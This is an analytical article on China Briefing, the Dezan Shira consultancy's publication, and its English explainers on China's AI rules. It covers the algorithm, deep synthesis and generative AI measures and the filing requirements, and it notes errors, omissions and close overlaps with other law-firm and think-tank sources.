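# China Briefing and its explainers on Chinese AI rules

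## The publication, its readers and the rules it explains

China Briefing is an English-language publication about law, tax and business in China for foreign investors. Its publisher, Asia Briefing, is an arm of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, which has advised foreign companies in China since 1992. Since 2021 China Briefing has also published free articles that summarize China's rules on artificial intelligence for business readers. The first covered algorithms that recommend videos and products, and later ones covered deepfakes, chatbots and the labels on AI-generated content. At a small foreign firm with no lawyer in China, one of these articles may well be the first account of a rule that anyone reads.

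### From promotional newsletter to free website

Chris Devonshire-Ellis founded both the consultancy and the publication. According to the company history on Asia Briefing's website, he wrote the first issue, a guide to setting up a representative office in China, "to promote the services" of Dezan Shira. Its 500 copies ran out immediately, and by the third issue the print run was 10,000.

The history dates all this to 1992, which is almost certainly a mistake. Dezan Shira opened in that year, but the same history has China Briefing holding its tenth anniversary parties in 2009 and printing its 100th issue at the start of 2010. At ten issues a year, the rate given in China Briefing's *About Us*, a hundred issues take ten years. Both clues point to 1999, the founding year on that page and also on a staff page that China Briefing put up in 2011. (The site's menu in May 2026 had the magazine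 starting in 2009, probably a slip for 1999.)

The sister titles followed the consultancy's expansion. India Briefing appeared in 2007 as Dezan Shira entered the Indian market, and Vietnam Briefing launched a year later, again alongside a new branch of the firm. ASEAN Briefing, on Southeast Asia, came in 2013 and Middle East Briefing in 2022. Devonshire-Ellis created the Asia Briefing brand in 2007 to group the titles, according to Asia Briefing's *Chris Devonshire-Ellis* page. China Briefing now has editions or sections in seven languages, including Chinese.

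In April 2026, the Singapore-based business services company Ascentium bought the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, and Asia Briefing with it (ASEAN Briefing, *Ascentium Acquires Dezan Shira & Associates*, 2026). Dezan Shira had more than 300 professionals in 27 offices at the time. Gordon (2026), in *Hillhouse-backed Ascentium buys fellow business services firm Dezan Shira*, reported for Fortune that Ascentium's name will eventually replace Dezan Shira's. A managing partner told him that most of the firm's customers were American or European five years earlier, whereas a third of its customers in Vietnam are now Chinese.

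Editors in Shanghai and the consultancy's staff write the articles, according to Asia Briefing's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an older page. The 2011 staff page listed six editors, one of whom had a law degree, and regular contributors from the consultancy, including a tax partner and an Australian lawyer. The AI explainers usually carry the name of a single writer. For example, Giulia Interesse wrote China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), about a draft standard for grading the security risks of AI applications.

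Around 2010, after giving the magazine away for ten years, China Briefing began charging US$10 an issue. Online news stayed free, as did the magazine for Dezan Shira's clients. Devonshire-Ellis explained that the magazine had to earn more income of its own and that the days of free, high-quality information were drawing to a close. But by 2026 China Briefing was offering free access to its subscriptions and publications to anyone who signed up, and its menu had "Download Now" beside the guides and magazines. Asia Briefing's *Media Partnership* page, which has no date, still describes credits for "paid content and bookstore products", so part of the catalog may cost money, although the AI explainers are free.

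### What the firm gets out of it

The first explainer in the AI series shows how a free article can bring in business for Dezan Shira. Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, mostly explains what the new rules require of online platforms. It then offers help to any business that needs "a compliant IT system in China" and gives an email address for the firm's technology advisers. The standard notice at the foot of the articles follows, with a list of the firm's offices and a general contact address.

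The publisher therefore has an interest in what readers conclude. A consultancy gains if a rule looks hard enough to need professional help. It also gains if China looks worth the trouble, because a company that stays away needs no adviser there. Either interest could shape an article without making it false, by affecting which duties get a paragraph, which get only a clause, and whether the article tells readers that a rule does not apply to them. Having offices in a dozen mainland cities might also make a firm polite about Chinese regulators. Huld's article is reassuring on this point, since it states bluntly that platforms must promote content that follows the Party line.

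But the firm also has good reason to keep its publications accurate, because they present it to potential clients. Gordon describes Dezan Shira as "best known for its Asia Briefing intelligence platform".

Such a publication is useful because the binding texts are in Chinese, and a company still deciding whether to enter the market may not want to pay a Chinese law firm to read them. Huld's article sets out the algorithm rules article by article in English tables, with a note that the translation is abridged and for reference only. Some of the professional literature requires a membership. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* covers the rules of mid-2026 for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but non-members can read only the opening. The law firm DLA Piper keeps a free guide to Chinese AI law, for much the same commercial reason as Dezan Shira. China Briefing differs mainly in its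 readers, who are more likely to run a business than to practice law.

### An article for investors

China Briefing's *AI in China* (2022) gives a good picture of that reader. Yi Wu wrote it in October 2022. Its subtitle lists regulations, market opportunities and challenges for investors, but the article covers the market first. Wu reports that China's AI market was worth about RMB 150 billion in 2021 and that a research company expected it to reach RMB 400 billion by 2025. The government was aiming for RMB 1 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030. Start-ups raised US$17 billion in 2021, almost a fifth of the world total.

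These numbers are now out of date, and they called for caution even when they were new. Wu's dollar conversions imply exchange rates from about 6.5 to about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, which suggests that the figures came from sources of different dates. They mainly show what investors were hearing in the weeks before ChatGPT came out.

After the section on the market, the article has a table of five official documents from 2021 and 2022, with the issuing body and a summary for each. One is a white paper from a research academy, another sets out ethical norms, and two are "guiding opinions", a form of policy statement. Only the fifth, the rules on recommendation algorithms, puts detailed and enforceable duties on companies. The table has no column for legal force, so a manager could easily assume that all five are equally binding. The entry for the algorithm rules covers the user's right to opt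 out and the ban on using personal data to charge consumers different prices, but it leaves out the duty to register certain algorithms with the regulator.

Wu gives more space to the incentives that two cities had just put into local law. Shenzhen would let companies test "low risk" AI products before any national or local norm existed, provided they met international standards. Shanghai promised some tolerance for minor infractions, and its departments could list violations that would bring no penalty. Such local detail is useful to investors, and a consultancy with offices in both cities can supply it.

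The last part of China Briefing's *AI in China* covers US export controls. In September 2022 the United States told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China, and on October 7, a week before the article appeared, it added wider controls on chips and chipmaking tools. Wu expects a "massive blow" to Chinese AI and recommends stockpiling chips, getting to know Chinese suppliers, and putting more money into research and talent while the government supports the industry. Wu concludes that the sector is still promising and open to foreign investment.

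None of this advice concerns the rules in the table. Regulation appears in the overview as one feature of the investment climate, next to subsidies and export controls. A reader who ran a shopping app in China would have learned that the country had a regulation on algorithms, and a good deal about graphics chips, but not whether the app's algorithm had to be filed with the authorities. That may be a fair choice for an overview, but a company that wanted to comply would have had to look elsewhere.

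### Laws, rules and standards

The relevant authority is usually the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online services and AI. Some explainers, including Huld's, wrongly call it the "Cybersecurity Administration". The CAC led the drafting of most of China's AI rules, runs algorithm registration and coordinates enforcement with other ministries.

What it issues are not laws in the strict sense. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* sorts the system into three layers:

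- **Laws** come from the national legislature, the National People's Congress, or from its Standing Committee. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law matter most for AI, although legislators wrote none of them specially for it.
- **Departmental rules** come from the CAC and the ministries, generally under the name of "provisions" or "measures". They bind companies, but the legislature does not vote on them, so an agency can bring one out fairly quickly when a new technology causes worry.
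- **National standards** supply the technical detail. A standard whose number begins with GB is mandatory. One that begins with GB/T is only a recommendation, though regulators often refer to it when they judge whether a company has complied.

English summaries tend to blur these ranks. Huld calls the CAC's rules on algorithms "regulations", a word that translators of Chinese law usually reserve for decrees of the State Council, China's cabinet, which rank one level higher. The difference matters to a company that breaks a rule, because the fine stated in a departmental rule may not be the heaviest penalty it faces. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the authorities penalize breaches of the AI rules under wider laws and can also suspend a service or a business license.

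Four instruments from the middle layer account for most of what China Briefing explains:

| Instrument | In force since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Provisions | March 1, 2022 | Algorithms that select, rank or recommend online content, or that assign work and orders |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | January 10, 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, deepfakes included |
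| Generative AI Measures | August 15, 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China |
| Labeling Measures | September 1, 2025 | Labels on content that AI has generated |

A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the Labeling Measures and specifies how to make the labels.

The later instruments did not replace the earlier ones, and their scopes overlap more than their titles suggest. The Algorithm Provisions, for instance, cover "generation and synthesis technology". A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may therefore have duties under all four instruments, and an explainer on any one of them would cover only some of those duties.

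The rules place most duties on the *provider*, the organization or person that offers the regulated service. Under the Generative AI Measures, providers include those who offer a model to others through a programming interface, as well as those who run their own app. The Deep Synthesis Provisions also place some duties on users and on companies that give providers technical support.

*Algorithm filing* means registering an algorithm's details with the CAC. A *security assessment* is a review of the risks that a service creates. These procedures are required only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", the official phrase for services that can influence public opinion or bring people together to act. The Algorithm Provisions introduced this test for AI services, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Measures use it too. For many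 foreign firms, the test is the most important part of the framework because it can determine whether they face paperwork with the regulator before they launch.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed this on November 4, a day after the state planning agency promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those the Standing Committee adopted two days later, which included laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. It also reports that the committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

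China has kept adding rules that cover AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, mentions AI for the first time, in an article that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen oversight but sets no detailed duties for companies. Measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed on July 15. Enforcement has also increased. In April the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had skipped their filings or left their content unlabeled, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), from late October, reflects this shift by focusing on enforcement and compliance, with the labeling duty as a main driver.

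## The explainers on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

Arendse Huld's article on the Algorithm Provisions first appeared on September 7, 2021, when they were still a draft. The CAC and three other agencies issued the final rule on December 31, and China Briefing updated the article six days later. The update left some old wording in place, such as a reference to "the proposed regulations" in the section on who is affected. Readers can check the article against DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), an English version of the final rule from a Stanford University project that also lists the main changes since the draft.

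### Huld on the Algorithm Provisions

Huld sorts the rule's provisions into three tables. The first lists technical and policy requirements, including regular reviews of algorithms, a database for spotting illegal content, and fair pay and hours for workers who get their orders from an app. The second lists "ethical" requirements, which cover "mainstream values", minors and the elderly. The third lists banned conduct, such as fake accounts, bought likes and price discrimination.

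The sorting is Huld's own. It makes the rule quick to scan, but a manager could take "ethical" to mean optional, when most of the duties in that table are binding. Huld also lists Article 12, on varying what users see and making ranking rules easier to understand, as a requirement, but the final text only encourages companies to do these things.

Huld considers Article 17 perhaps the most significant of the technical requirements. It requires providers to offer either results that do not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the service has attached to them, such as "new parent" or "likes running shoes". Huld notes that developers will have to build an interface for this, and calls it a world first. By mid-March 2022, many of China's most popular apps had added an off button, according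 to *China's Algorithm Regulation*, a commentary published that spring by the law firm Linklaters.

The article is less reliable on numbering. Huld's first table cites Article 15 for the license that an online news service needs, but the license is in Article 13, and Article 15 is about unfair competition. The third table has both articles right. DigiChina lists the news license among the additions to the final text, so the mistake probably came in with the January update. It would waste a few minutes for a reader who looked up the rule and embarrass one who copied the number into a compliance memo.

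Huld reports fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (about US$1,570 to 15,700 at the time) for companies that refuse to correct a violation or cause serious consequences. Huld calls these sums insignificant for a large technology company and warns that overlapping laws could bring much larger fines. Both points are correct, but the fines cover only some of the duties. Article 31 applies them to the off switch and the review of algorithms, for instance, while Article 32 leaves price discrimination and the protection of minors to other laws. Huld also doesn't mention that the authorities can order a service to stop updating its information for a time in the same serious cases, which could hurt a company more than the fine.

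Huld expected that small companies would struggle to rebuild their systems, that many would not fully comply in the short term, and that regulators would hand out fines inconsistently. Some of the rules' wording was also vague, and Huld asked what counts as content "beneficial to the health of body and mind".

Later evidence mostly supports the forecast, although compliance by large companies has also been uneven. The CAC ran a campaign on the new rule from April to the end of 2022. In January 2026 it issued a trial "negative list" of bad algorithmic practices in food delivery, e-commerce and other consumer services. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that Meituan, JD.com and other big platforms made 63 changes in response. But the CAC admitted that some platforms had fixed only selected problems or were waiting for their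 competitors to move first.

Huld writes that foreign firms must also comply if they run an app or online service that uses such algorithms, but does not mention that Article 2 limits the rule to services in mainland China. It is plausible that a company that makes a visible effort and talks to the authorities is likely to get more lenient treatment, even if its compliance is imperfect. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that local CAC offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025 and fined 521 operators. The figures cover all internet enforcement and do not show which companies were treated leniently, but they suggest that regulators more often start with talks than with a fine.

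Huld's last piece of advice is that companies active both in China and abroad will probably have to "decouple" the two operations. The Algorithm Provisions don't require this. Decoupling makes sense for a social network that must promote Party-approved content in China but would not want to elsewhere. A shop has less reason to do it, and Huld adds that in less sensitive fields the changes will be "more technical than ethical".

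### The missing duty to file

Huld never mentions algorithm filing. The tables stop at Article 21, and the filing duty begins at Article 24, in the chapter on supervision. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must file within ten working days of launch. The duty was probably in the draft as well, since DigiChina does not list it among the changes.

Filing takes place online, in a system that opened on the day the rule took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun has described the procedure from its own cases, in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*. Together with the rule itself, its account gives these steps:

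1. The company enters its own details and uploads a form on who is responsible for algorithm security and what internal policies they follow. An official has to approve this before the company can go on.
2. The company describes the algorithm. It submits a self-assessment of the risks and the measures against them, and a short public description of how the algorithm works and what it is for.
3. The company lists the products that use the algorithm and what they do.
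4. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to accept a complete application, issue a filing number and publish the entry. If papers are missing, it must explain the refusal within the same period. In Zhong Lun's experience, corrections can stretch the process past two months.
5. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. It must report any change in the filed details within ten working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if it ends the service.

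The regulator learns more about companies' algorithms than the public does. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) of the Carnegie Endowment studied the registry's user manual. They found that companies must name each training dataset and its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The published entries were usually a single page and very general. Weibo's entry for its list of trending searches, for example, adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du also concluded that filing does not appear to give the government access to the code, which would have been useful information for a foreign company worried about trade secrets.

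Filing an ordinary recommendation algorithm is not especially hard. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics* and found the filing "largely a formality", unlike the separate one for generative AI models. But Huld's article omits the requirement, so a company relying on it can easily miss the filing. The company could add an off switch, clean up its tags and train its moderators, and still be in breach two weeks after launch. Huld's advice to talk to the authorities is also much less useful to readers who don't know about the one form that the rule obliges some companies to send them.

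Huld was not the only writer to leave out the filing requirement in early 2022. Sheehan and Du recall that it "went largely unremarked upon at the time", and the CAC did not publish its first 30 entries until August. But some explainers did include it. Arnold & Porter's *Have Your Websites and Online Services Become Unlawful in China?* (2022), also written for foreign companies, gave it one sentence in March, which would have been enough in Huld's explainer to send a reader to the rule. Linklaters mentions the self-assessment report as well.

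The omission is also evidence against the suspicion that Dezan Shira makes rules look difficult in order to sell advice, because filing is the sort of paperwork clients pay for. Zhong Lun recommends hiring outside lawyers to prepare it.

### The deep synthesis article

China Briefing published its explainer on the next rule in the series, *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*, in late 2022, a few weeks before the rule took effect. It has a short section on filing, which explains that services able to influence public opinion must follow the procedure in the Algorithm Provisions and display their filing numbers. This fills part of the gap in Huld's article, but only for readers who also open the second article, and they might skip it if they think it is about deepfakes.

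The headline could lead readers to think the rule covers only deepfakes. China Briefing writes that deep synthesis is "commonly known as" deepfake technology, and that the concept applies specifically to media in which one person's likeness replaces another's. The rule covers far more. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in full in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defines the term in Article 23 and gives six groups of examples. Face swapping is in one group, and others include question-and-answer dialogues, music and 3D models.

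China Briefing lists five of the six groups a few lines later, so readers who continue can correct their first impression. The list omits image work that does not involve faces or bodies, such as generating, enhancing or restoring a picture, which is the most likely use for many businesses. A furniture company whose app generated pictures of a sofa in a customer's living room could read both the headline and the list and conclude that the rule did not apply to it.

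China Briefing also defines providers as including *technical supporters*, which supply providers with technology, although Article 23 separates the two. They share some duties, such as protecting training data and reviewing their algorithms, but only providers must verify users' identities, review what users enter and generate, and set up a channel for complaints. A foreign software firm that sold a voice tool to a Chinese app might conclude from the article that it had to verify the identities of the app's users.

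The merged definition can also mislead the app's owner. According to Zhong Lun, a company that buys the technology must file as a provider even if its supplier has already filed. A company that plays both roles for the same algorithm must file once for each role.

The most serious gap is that China Briefing does not mention consent, the rule's most direct protection for the victim of a deepfake. Article 14 applies to any service that lets users edit faces, voices or other biometric information. The provider and the technical supporter must prompt the user to notify the person whose data is being edited and to get that person's separate consent. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in an April 2026 overview, advises building a separate consent pop-up into the editing process. China Briefing's paragraph on personal information only refers readers to the existing data laws and lists the internal systems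 that a provider needs.

The article does better on security assessments. It correctly reports that providers must carry one out for tools that edit faces or voices. Article 15 imposes this duty without the usual public-opinion test, so it applies to small services as well as large ones. China Briefing does not mention that a company may do the assessment itself instead of hiring a professional body.

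### A retailer with both features

Suppose a European cosmetics retailer runs a shopping app in mainland China. The app recommends products based on a customer's past purchases. It also lets customers try on make-up in a photo of themselves or a friend, using a face-editing tool that the retailer bought from a Chinese software company. The retailer's manager reads only the two explainers.

The two articles would give the manager a reasonable list of tasks. After Huld's article, the retailer would add an off switch and a page for deleting tags to the app, and stop adjusting prices to customers' habits. After the second, it would verify users' identities, assess the security of the face-editing tool, label the tool's output and look into filing. The table compares some of the main duties with what the manager would have read.

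| Duty | Where it is | In the explainers? |
|---|---|---|
| Let users switch off recommendations and delete tags | Algorithm Provisions, Article 17 | Yes |
| No unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits | Algorithm Provisions, Article 21 | Yes |
| Give users a way to complain | Algorithm Provisions, Article 22; Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 12 | No |
| File the recommendation algorithm, if the public-opinion test applies | Algorithm Provisions, Article 24 | Not directly |
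| Verify the identity of people who use the face-editing tool | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 9 | Yes |
| Prompt users to notify the person pictured and get consent | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 14 | No |
| Assess the security of the face-editing tool | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 15 | Yes |
| File the face-editing algorithm, if the same test applies | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 19 | Yes |

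It is unclear whether the public-opinion test would cover this retailer. Shopping apps are not exempt, since Alibaba's Taobao was on the CAC's first list, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022). But Taobao is enormous, and a single brand could argue that its app influences opinions only about cosmetics. Customer reviews or live streams would weaken that argument. The retailer should ask a lawyer or the local CAC office, but nothing in Huld's article would prompt it to. An alert manager might still see the need from the second article, which names the algorithm rule as the source of the filing procedure.

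The retailer might first learn of a problem from an app store. Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires stores to check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis services, and stores can refuse or remove an app that breaks the rules. Zhong Lun reports that the major stores began reviewing AI apps before launch. Neither explainer mentions app stores, so the retailer could schedule a launch to suit its marketing and then have to wait two months for a filing number.

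Without a consent prompt, customers could also upload a photograph of a friend, or anyone else, and alter the person's face. The retailer would breach Article 14 each time it offered them the function without the prompt. Adding it would have taken the retailer's developers very little time.

Latham & Watkins's *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* confirms that these duties still apply alongside the 2026 measures on human-like AI services. Pricing has become a more sensitive issue since Huld wrote. Under the CAC's campaign, the big platforms have promised not to vary the price of the same product by browsing history, spending record or willingness to pay. The article numbers may also change. In July 2026 the CAC proposed expanding China's basic regulation on internet services from 27 articles to 94, and the draft includes duties on recommendation algorithms,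 according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

### Two attitudes to the regulator

The two articles come from the same publisher, about a year apart, and read quite differently. Huld writes as an observer of Chinese politics, and explains that "positive" content means patriotic and family-friendly stories in line with the Party's values, and that political activism is among the things platforms should not promote. Huld doubts that regulators can enforce the rule smoothly, but credits them for taking on fake news and online abuse, which trouble other governments too.

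China Briefing is more deferential in the deep synthesis article. It presents the rule as part of Xi Jinping's vision for the digital economy and repeats the CAC's stated aims without comment. It lists real-name registration, the logging of users' activity and a database for identifying illegal content under the heading "Transparency". "Surveillance" would have been more accurate, because these measures make users visible to the provider and, through it, to the state. The article also doesn't mention Article 4, which requires services to keep to "the correct political direction".

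The article opens by offering to explain the potential impact on businesses, but its closing section is mostly about governments. It suggests that if the Chinese rules succeed, other countries might adopt and build on them. Such speculation was common, and Linklaters had wondered how long the algorithm rules would remain unique to China. But China Briefing names no country that was considering the Chinese model, and its own example doesn't show others following China, because the European Parliament had acted on deepfakes before China announced the final rule.

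## The explainers on generative AI

China finished the Deep Synthesis Provisions on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As written, the rule already covered most generative AI, but its drafters had deepfakes in mind. According to Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), CAC officials soon judged it insufficient for chatbots. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of a new rule for comment. China Briefing wrote one article on the draft, another on the final rule, and a third, in 2024, on a technical standard that supports it.

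### The draft of April 2023

China Briefing's *Understanding China’s New Regulations on Generative AI* describes a strict draft fairly and dates it correctly. It explains that the draft would apply to any provider with users in mainland China, even one based abroad. The draft did not distinguish between a company that builds a model and one that puts the model into an app, so both would be responsible for what the model produced. Providers would have to submit a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch, check users' real names and prevent discrimination. Fines would range from RMB 10,000 to 100,000. After a model produced prohibited content, its provider would have three months to prevent it from doing so again.

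The article mentions only briefly the hardest requirement, that providers ensure what their models generate is accurate. It appears in a list, between unfair competition and the protection of users' data. Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet this requirement, because language models make things up and learn from text scraped from millions of websites. A company planning a Chinese chatbot in the spring of 2023 needed to know that full compliance might be impossible.

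The article ends with a section on business prospects. It praises China's "favorable regulatory environment" and advises investors to align with the government's objectives and take the incentives on offer. It also gives Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, as an example of AI regulation.

### The final Measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Generative AI Measures in July 2023, and the measures took effect on August 15. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* came out after the announcement but before the measures took effect. It dates the draft to May, contradicting China Briefing's earlier article. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the draft's exact date, April 11.

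Readers can check the rest against the full English translation in AGORA of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

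China Briefing states the main rule correctly but omits a condition from the exemption. It writes that the Measures exclude services "developed and utilized by enterprises", without adding that these services must not be offered to the public. Read literally, this would exempt nearly every generative AI company. A careful reader can infer the condition from the previous sentence, which limits the rule to services for the general public. The Measures don't apply to a German machine maker whose engineers in Shanghai use a model to draft manuals, but they would apply if the company put the same model on its Chinese website to answer customers' questions.

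The article's list of duties is more dependable:

- **Content.** Providers bear the legal responsibility of a content producer. When they find illegal content they must stop it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities (Articles 9 and 14).
- **Training data.** Data and underlying models must come from lawful sources. Providers must respect intellectual property, and need consent or another legal basis to use personal information (Article 7). They must also give clear rules to the people who annotate the data, and check samples of their work (Article 8).
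- **Users.** Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully pass on what users type. They must handle complaints, and requests to see or delete personal data (Articles 11 and 15).

Generated content also needs tags, under Article 12.

But the explainer never mentions Article 4 of the Measures, which requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and lists the content they may not generate, from separatism to "fake and harmful information". It also requires steps against discrimination. China Briefing had covered both the content rules and discrimination when it wrote about the draft. Both were still as important, and a foreign company would find it harder to work out what Article 4 expects of a chatbot than what a complaints channel is.

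### What the CAC softened

China Briefing correctly says that the final version is more flexible than the draft. The table compares the changes China Briefing lists with some of the main changes, taken from PwC's comparison, China Briefing's article on the draft, and the final text.

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures | In China Briefing's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | All services for the public | Only services that meet the public-opinion test | No |
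| Accuracy of training data | Ensure it | Take effective measures to increase it | No |
| Users' real names | Providers must check them | No such duty | Yes |
| Correcting a model after illegal output | Within three months | No deadline | Yes |
| Fines | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 | None in the Measures, but other laws apply | Partly |

The two missing changes probably mattered most to a company deciding whether to launch. One could exempt it from the paperwork, and the other replaced an impossible promise with a duty to try.

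Two of the changes that China Briefing lists are smaller than they look. The Measures dropped the draft's real-name requirement, but the Deep Synthesis Provisions still have one and cover most of the same services. The Measures also dropped the draft's fines, but Article 21 leaves penalties to broader laws, and where those laws set no penalty, regulators can still suspend a service in serious cases. China Briefing lists the removal of the fines under the heading "Alleviated punishments" and does not mention Article 21.

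China Briefing also presents Article 19, on government requests for information about training data and algorithms, as new, although its article on the draft had already listed a very similar duty. It leaves out Article 19's order that officials keep the trade secrets they learn during inspections confidential, which foreign companies would have liked to read.

### The provisions on foreign firms

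The most serious omissions affect China Briefing's own readers. Under Article 20, if a service offered from outside the mainland breaks Chinese law or the Measures, the CAC notifies the relevant authorities, which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures". In practice, they can block the service.

The law firm Covington explained Article 20 on its blog, Inside Privacy, on July 14, 2023. In its reading, the article does not let Chinese regulators audit a foreign provider, but the threat of losing access to the market may push the provider to comply anyway. Covington also noted that the Measures do not expressly forbid people or companies in China from using foreign services. China Briefing says only that the rule exempts technologies aimed at users outside China. A software company with Chinese customers but no Chinese office could conclude that the Measures did not apply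 to it, although China Briefing had said the opposite about the draft.

Under Article 23, a provider must get a permit for a generative AI service where a law or administrative regulation requires one. China Briefing turns this into a general duty for providers to obtain "relevant administrative approvals". It omits Article 23's only other sentence, which requires foreign investment in generative AI services to comply with the laws on foreign investment.

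The foreign investment sentence requires companies to follow the investment rules, which determine whether foreigners may own a given kind of business and on what terms. It adds no ban of its own. PwC wrote in August 2023 that those rules did not yet cover generative AI, and took the sentence as a hint that they might later. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025) describes the Measures as expressly permitting foreign-invested companies to offer generative AI where investment law allows it. "Expressly" is too strong for a sentence that only uses the words "shall comply". On either reading, a foreign investor should check the investment rules before setting up the company.

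### Two filings instead of one

China Briefing accurately reports that Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing from services that meet the public-opinion test. In the summer of 2023, it could not yet report how regulators would apply the article. Regulators later created a separate procedure for generative AI, usually called *model filing*, which the Measures do not mention by name.

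In 2024, lawyers told Bit Wise how the algorithm and model filings fit together. A company would normally file its algorithm first. For a chatbot or image generator open to the public, it then also had to file the model, submitting a self-assessment, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, among other papers. It also had to give the provincial CAC office accounts to test the model before launch. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds.

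Specialists disagreed on what to call this process. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who saw it as mere registration, while Sheehan thought it worked more like a license, because officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. "License" seems the better word if a regulator can test a product and keep it off the market.

The double requirement still exists. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe it as "dual filing", with algorithms going to the central CAC and generative AI to its provincial offices. However, in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), the CAC announced a single website for generative AI, algorithm and deep synthesis filings from November 9, 2026, and closed the old algorithm filing system the same day.

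There is also a shorter route for companies that use somebody else's model. Suppose the cosmetics retailer with the shopping app adds a chatbot that gives advice on skin care. Its options look roughly like this, if the public-opinion test applies:

- It can build the chatbot on a Chinese model that has already completed its filing. It then registers the chatbot with the local CAC office, and displays the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app.
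- It can train its own model, or bring in a foreign one that nobody has filed. It would then face the full model filing, including the tests.
- It can run the chatbot from France and risk a block under Article 20.

The test probably applies. According to Bit Wise, officials generally treated every generative AI product open to the public as meeting it, and may have treated some products for business customers the same way.

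Many companies have chosen registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the national filing and local offices had registered 435 applications by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the totals at 1,245 and 955 by October 31, 2026. Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. The totals include only successful filings and registrations, so they don't show how many companies gave up or are still waiting.

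Foreign brands can get their AI services approved. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple and Samsung were among seven companies whose phone AI services the CAC cleared in July. Apple had announced its service, which relies on local partners in China, two years earlier. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026), Alibaba said that Apple would integrate its Qwen model, and Baidu said that it was helping to develop features. In November, AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reported that Apple had extended the registration to iPads and Macs.

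### Overlaps with Covington and Carnegie

China Briefing's article on the final Measures closely resembles Covington's post. The three definitions are almost word for word the same, including the unusual "text(s), picture(s), audio and video(s)". Both articles list the duties in the same order under mostly the same headings, although Covington has an extra item on contracts. They also name the same three deletions from the draft in the same order, and call the regulator the "Cybersecurity Administration".

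Both articles also leave the word for "services" (服务) out of the Measures' official Chinese title. Two people who translate the same rule will make many of the same choices, but they are less likely to drop the same word from its title.

Some of the background and analysis is just as close to Sheehan's paper, which Carnegie published on July 10, three days before the CAC announced the Measures. Sheehan wrote that some companies had to complete "over five separate filings for the same app", each for a different algorithm, such as those for recommendations or content filtering. China Briefing writes that companies "may need to undergo multiple filings for the same app" and gives the same two examples. Its sentences on China's 2017 AI plan and on the contrast with the European Union's AI Act also follow Sheehan's wording.

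China Briefing's version is less precise. Sheehan was describing what had already happened under the algorithm registry, but China Briefing drops the number and places the point in a discussion of the Generative AI Measures. China Briefing also reverses Sheehan's explanation that the Algorithm Provisions bar companies from using algorithms for anti-competitive practices, describing the earlier rules as "promoting anti-competitive business practices".

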